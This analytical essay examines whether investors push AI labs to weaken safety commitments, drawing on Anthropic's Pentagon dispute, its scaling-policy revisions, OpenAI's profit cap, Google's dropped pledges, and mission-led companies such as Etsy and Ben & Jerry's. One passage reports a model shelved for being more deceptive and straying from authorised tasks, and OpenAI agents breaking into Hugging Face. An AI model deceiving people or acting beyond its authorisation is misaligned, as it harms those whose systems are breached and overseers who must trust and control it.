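In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that AI companies let it use their models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The department set a deadline of February 27. The day before, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could have stopped many military contractors from using its products.

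The contract was worth about $200 million, around 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but the designation put much more revenue at risk. This gave investors a reason to want the restrictions relaxed, and reporters asked them about it within days.

*Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards* (Seetharaman, Hu and Dastin) draws on interviews with seven people familiar with the matter. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had been in contact with Anthropic's executives, and Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Some investors were also calling their contacts in the Trump administration. The main aim of these talks was to avoid the designation. Some investors were frustrated with Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". All seven sources said investors had also repeated their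 support for the company.

Some investors thought Amodei could no longer back down, because he would alienate employees and the customers who had chosen Anthropic because of his stance. This is a commercial argument for keeping a commitment, and it came from people who wanted the dispute to end.

Amazon gave Anthropic little help in private. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (2026). Investors' silence is hard to interpret, though, because another investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia did write a letter objecting to the use of a risk designation in a procurement dispute, but the letter did not name Anthropic (Reuters, *Big tech group supports Anthropic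 in Pentagon fight*, 2026).

Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic and found them divided. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's position but wanted it to be realistic about what America's adversaries were building. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company outright. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would be a "net positive", and that Amodei had done the right thing even if it turned out not to be. Those willing to be named mostly ran small firms, and one of the six had already sold. Anthropic had roughly 270 investors, and the views of the largest would have mattered far more.

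None of these reports describes an investor threatening to withhold money or invoking a contractual right. Investors pressed for a settlement and a softer tone, but Anthropic kept its two restrictions. As a result, the designation went ahead, and a federal appeals court upheld it in September, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Investors as a group continued to fund the company, putting in another $65 billion in May at two and a half times February's valuation.

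This is decent evidence that a commitment can survive investors' displeasure, but the commitment was not very costly to keep. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store that weekend, and one of Reuters' sources put annualised revenue at $19 billion, up from $14 billion a few weeks before. The fourth premise is about expensive commitments, such as a long pause in training, which would cost far more than losing one government contract.

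### Why an investor might pay for safety

Some investors treat safety as part of the product. One who had dinner with Amodei in 2023, while Anthropic was raising its Series D, told Mathews that language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and a business that lets an AI system read its files will care what the system does with them. This reasoning supports safeguards that customers can notice more than it supports precautions against a rare catastrophe, which look like an expense with no return until the catastrophe happens.

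Legal liability gives investors another reason to preserve safety commitments, and California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows that the risk is real. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and the lab was worth $1 trillion, other people would bear the remaining $4 trillion, and investors would have no financial reason to consider that loss.

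Investors with wide holdings lose more if a lab causes a major accident. Suppose Larkspur could raise its value by 4% by skipping three months of testing. The Series C fund and a pension fund each hold a $250 million stake, so each would gain $10 million. The pension fund also owns $100 billion of shares in other companies. Skipping the tests adds some chance of an accident that would wipe out Larkspur and take 5% off the value of every other company. Both funds would then lose their $250 million stakes, and the pension fund would lose another $5 billion on its other shares.

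| | Series C fund | Pension fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from skipping the tests | $10m | $10m |
| Loss if the accident happens | $250m | $5,250m |
| Wants the tests if the added chance is above | 1 in 25 | 1 in 525 |

The pension fund is 21 times as cautious for purely financial reasons. It would still accept an added 1 in 1,000 risk of the accident, which people who might die in it could reasonably refuse.

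Widely diversified investors also tend to have little control over labs. Venture funds, which negotiate vetoes and board seats, concentrate on a few companies they expect to grow enormously. Index funds own shares in nearly every listed company, but they buy after a listing, and at Anthropic all the ordinary voting shares together carry just under half of the general vote. Amazon and Google own large businesses that an AI catastrophe would damage, but they also earn money by selling computing power to Anthropic.

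### Funding rounds and changes to commitments

If investors use their rights to weaken safety commitments, changes to those commitments should tend to follow funding rounds or appear in the rounds' terms. The table lists the main changes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the nearest funding for each.

| Date | Company | Nearby funding | Change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
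| 2019 | OpenAI | First outside investors; $1bn from Microsoft | Caps investors' returns | New limit |
| January 2023 onwards | OpenAI | About $10bn from Microsoft | Cap due to rise by 20% a year from 2025 | Weaker |
| May 2023 | Anthropic | Series C | Creates the trust's stock | Stronger |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Up to $4bn from Amazon, six days later | First Responsible Scaling Policy | Stronger |
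| December 2023 | OpenAI | Employees' share sale pending | First Preparedness Framework | Stronger |
| May 2024 | Google | None | First Frontier Safety Framework | Stronger |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | $4bn more from Amazon in November | Less precise thresholds; wider exception for rivals' conduct | Mostly weaker |
| February 2025 | Google | None | Drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Weaker |
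| April 2025 | OpenAI | Round led by SoftBank, two weeks earlier | Framework allows looser safeguards if a rival has none | Partly weaker |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | None that month | Narrows the insider threats its security must stop | Weaker |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | SoftBank's deadline nine weeks away | Removes the cap; accepts duties to two states | Mixed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn at $380bn, twelve days earlier | Drops the pause commitment; adds risk reports | Weaker on pausing |
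| September 2026 | OpenAI | None announced | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Held |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Public offering | Amodei promises to take "as long as is necessary" over safety | Stronger, but only a statement |

The profit cap fits the pessimistic argument best. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year. At that rate, a limit of 100 times an investor's money becomes 619 times after a decade. The next two large rounds made some of the money conditional on ending or restructuring the arrangement. There is no public evidence that investors' contracts required the changes in the table's other rows.

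Timing alone is weaker evidence than it looks that funding rounds cause labs to weaken safety commitments. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic weakened its policy in steps, each at a higher valuation. It cites SaferAI, a group that grades labs' risk management, which cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. But Anthropic's valuation rose at every round, so anything it did later, good or bad, came at a higher valuation. *Two Anthropics* reports that the valuation doubled from $183 billion to $380 billion in five months.

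Anthropic announced four large rounds of preferred stock between October 2024 and July 2026: on March 3 and September 2, 2025, and on February 12 and May 28, 2026. About 39% of the days in that period were within 30 days of an announcement. The company revised its scaling policy eight times, so about three revisions would be expected to fall within 30 days of an announcement by chance. Four did, and chance would produce four or more over a third of the time.

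The count does not distinguish revisions that weakened the policy from those that only tidied its wording. It also would not capture the influence of a round on managers who soften a policy months ahead because they know what the next investors will want. It does show that February's twelve-day gap is not evidence by itself, because a company that raises money this often will make most changes shortly before or after a round.

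### The reasons Anthropic gave in February 2026

The earlier Responsible Scaling Policy described itself as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, for example, but this did not prove that they were dangerous.
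- Governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had stalled.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The policy's authors cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model files as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The company did not mention investors in either explanation.

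*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gives the most careful account of what changed. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It turned some stronger future measures, such as security good enough to stop theft by a hostile state, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a report on its models' overall risks every three to six months. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

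Williams and Freund also found that the old commitment had always been conditional. A footnote in the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened the footnote to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

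Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the original design had been too ambitious. He wanted readers to judge each change on its merits, and wrote that it "should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". One critic commented on the post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another commenter suggested a financial motive, though not one involving outside investors. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so his household stood to gain a great deal from the company's growth.

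Investors' usual rights made no difference. Anthropic could delete the pause language by itself, so investors who wanted it gone did not need a veto or a board seat, and those who wanted to keep it could not have stopped the change.

### The reasons OpenAI and Google gave

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and planned to handle it through its rules for users and other policies. SoftBank's funding round had been announced two weeks earlier, but such a framework takes months to rewrite, and no published term of the round mentions the framework.

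OpenAI cited competition as well as investors in explaining why it was removing the profit cap. Altman wrote to employees in May 2025 that capped profits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". If several companies are likely to share the profits, a cap on one of them protects the public less. But the change also gave investors what they had asked for, so the competition argument doesn't rule out investor pressure as a cause.

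Google is a useful comparison because its AI lab, Google DeepMind, is funded from the parent company's profits and has no venture investors, funding rounds or investor directors. Google nevertheless dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a colleague explained the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. In the version of its Frontier Safety Framework published at the same time, Google warned that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

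Three companies with very different owners thus let their safety frameworks take rivals' conduct into account within about six months: Anthropic in October 2024, Google in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025. Negotiated investor rights can't explain Google's decision. Competition can explain all three, and so can imitation, since Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Google's case shows what happens without venture contracts, but Google still has shareholders who care about its share price, so it doesn't show what would happen without a need to make money.

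### Commitments that held at a cost

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a few weeks before its planned release. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Investors had a commercial interest in the release, but none is known to have tried to force it.

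Shelving the model had a limited cost because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode also came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Another incident could have led to lawsuits and lost customers, and a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product anyway, so shelving it may have been the profitable choice. A stronger test would be whether the company would hold back a model for a year because of a risk to outsiders, even if the model worked well and customers wanted it.

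On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, and two days later it refused the Pentagon. Its founders, investors and need for money were the same on both days. Neither a general theory that investors erode commitments nor one that the company keeps its word easily explains both decisions.

The likely consequences were very different, however. The Pentagon restrictions put a small contract and an uncertain amount of other business at risk, but they also won Anthropic customers and goodwill among its staff. With an open-ended pause, the company could have lost its position in the industry. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes this argument about the pause and concludes that nobody had to force the company to drop the promise, because competition had turned it into a handicap. Both cases fit that view, but they also fit the simpler one that Anthropic's leaders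 cared more about the Pentagon restrictions and had stopped believing that a pause by one company would do any good.

### Etsy, Ben & Jerry's and other mission-led companies

Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon's *The Future or Fancy?* (2021) found that ordinary, profit-seeking venture firms were funding Delaware public benefit corporations, which have a social purpose as part of their legal form. This suggests that a lab doesn't have to give up its legal purpose to raise money. But the form requires little of directors, so investors give up little by accepting it. Their willingness to invest at the start also doesn't show what they will do when the purpose becomes expensive.

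Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, raised venture money for a decade while promoting its social values. In 2012, the nonprofit B Lab certified it as a B Corp, a label for companies that meet B Lab's social and environmental standards. Etsy kept the label through several private rounds and its 2015 listing. Its share price then fell. In May 2017, an activist fund with about 2% of the stock publicly demanded changes, and the board replaced the chief executive and began laying off staff. That November, Etsy gave up the certification because B Lab would have required it to become a public benefit corporation to keep it.

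The pressure on Etsy came from the stock market. The activist investor used no special contractual right and needed only a low share price and the possibility that other shareholders would agree with it. A fund with 2% of Anthropic could make the same complaints, but it couldn't threaten to win a vote against founders with a fixed majority. Etsy's commitment was also weak because it was a private certification, which the company could drop without asking its shareholders.

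Ben & Jerry's had a much stronger arrangement. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an 11-seat board on which nine directors chose their own successors. These nine had primary responsibility for the social mission and brand integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. Fried and Reiter describe two decades in which the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. By the board's account, its objection in 2008 saved a Vermont factory that management had proposed to close.

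In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the Israeli licensee's right to make and sell the ice cream, because the licensee also sold it in Israeli-controlled territories. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to keep selling there permanently. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business, and by the end of 2025 the board's chair and most of its members had left.

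Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors hurt investors and also got the opposite of what they wanted. They say the same of OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman. They conclude that guardians whom investors can't remove may do too much as well as too little, and they consider Anthropic's override a sensible limit. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

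Parts of their case are open to doubt. Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of market value in the months after the announcement, but the company also warned investors about rising costs that same week. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not caused Altman's dismissal, so OpenAI is an uncertain example of guardians defeating their own safety mission.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) instead attributes the structure's failure to the parent, a sole shareholder with different motives that could mistreat its subsidiary unchecked. In both accounts, the Ben & Jerry's directors had a written right, but Unilever ran the business, paid the bills and chose the managers, so it could get the result it wanted in another way. Anthropic's trust doesn't run the business either, but it elects most of the board that appoints the chief executive, a power the Ben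 & Jerry's directors lacked.

### Competition, founders and investors as rival explanations

For most of the weakened commitments at AI labs, competition is a better explanation than investors' use of their rights. It is the reason the companies gave, it also applies to Google, and it explains why the new exceptions refer to rivals' behaviour. Companies have a motive to blame their rivals, though, since it sounds better than blaming their shareholders. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, found the press's account of a retreat under competitive pressure oversimplified but not wrong. Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two labs have guardians, less cautious companies will take up whatever profitable work those labs abandon.

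Competition and investor pressure are hard to separate, however. A lab that falls behind loses customers and staff, and also finds it harder to raise money. Managers who expect this may weaken a safety policy before any investor asks. This is the outcome the pessimists predicted, but it happens without any investor using a control right. An investor who has never mentioned safety can still influence it by preferring to fund whichever lab is ahead.

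The founders' choices also matter. Anthropic's founders had enough power to defend the pause commitment, and the people who removed it argued publicly that the commitment was a mistake. At OpenAI, managers had wanted a conventional structure before investors made it a condition. In both companies, the leaders' views matched the investors' interests, so we can't tell from the record who would have prevailed if they had disagreed. The Pentagon dispute is the closest case to such a disagreement, and the founders prevailed in it.

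Tallarita's recent comments shift the emphasis from new investors to insiders. He told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to pressure the company. He also pointed to employees, who may have a vote on whether the trust survives and whose combined equity NPR put at an estimated $232 billion. The pessimistic argument can hold without its third premise if the people who already have control come to want what a new investor would have wanted.

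Three cases are too few to establish how often commitments fail. All three companies weakened a public commitment within a few years, but even if only half of all labs would ever do so, three labs picked at random would all do so one time in eight. The three companies are also not independent cases, because they copy and react to one another. The table leaves out anything investors said in private, and any promises a company never made because it knew investors would object.

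A single case can still disprove a general claim. The Pentagon dispute shows that a lab does not always give way when major investors are unhappy, and Google's reversal shows that a lab without venture investors may not keep its promises. OpenAI's profit cap shows that investors can make their funding conditional on ending a commitment and get what they asked for.
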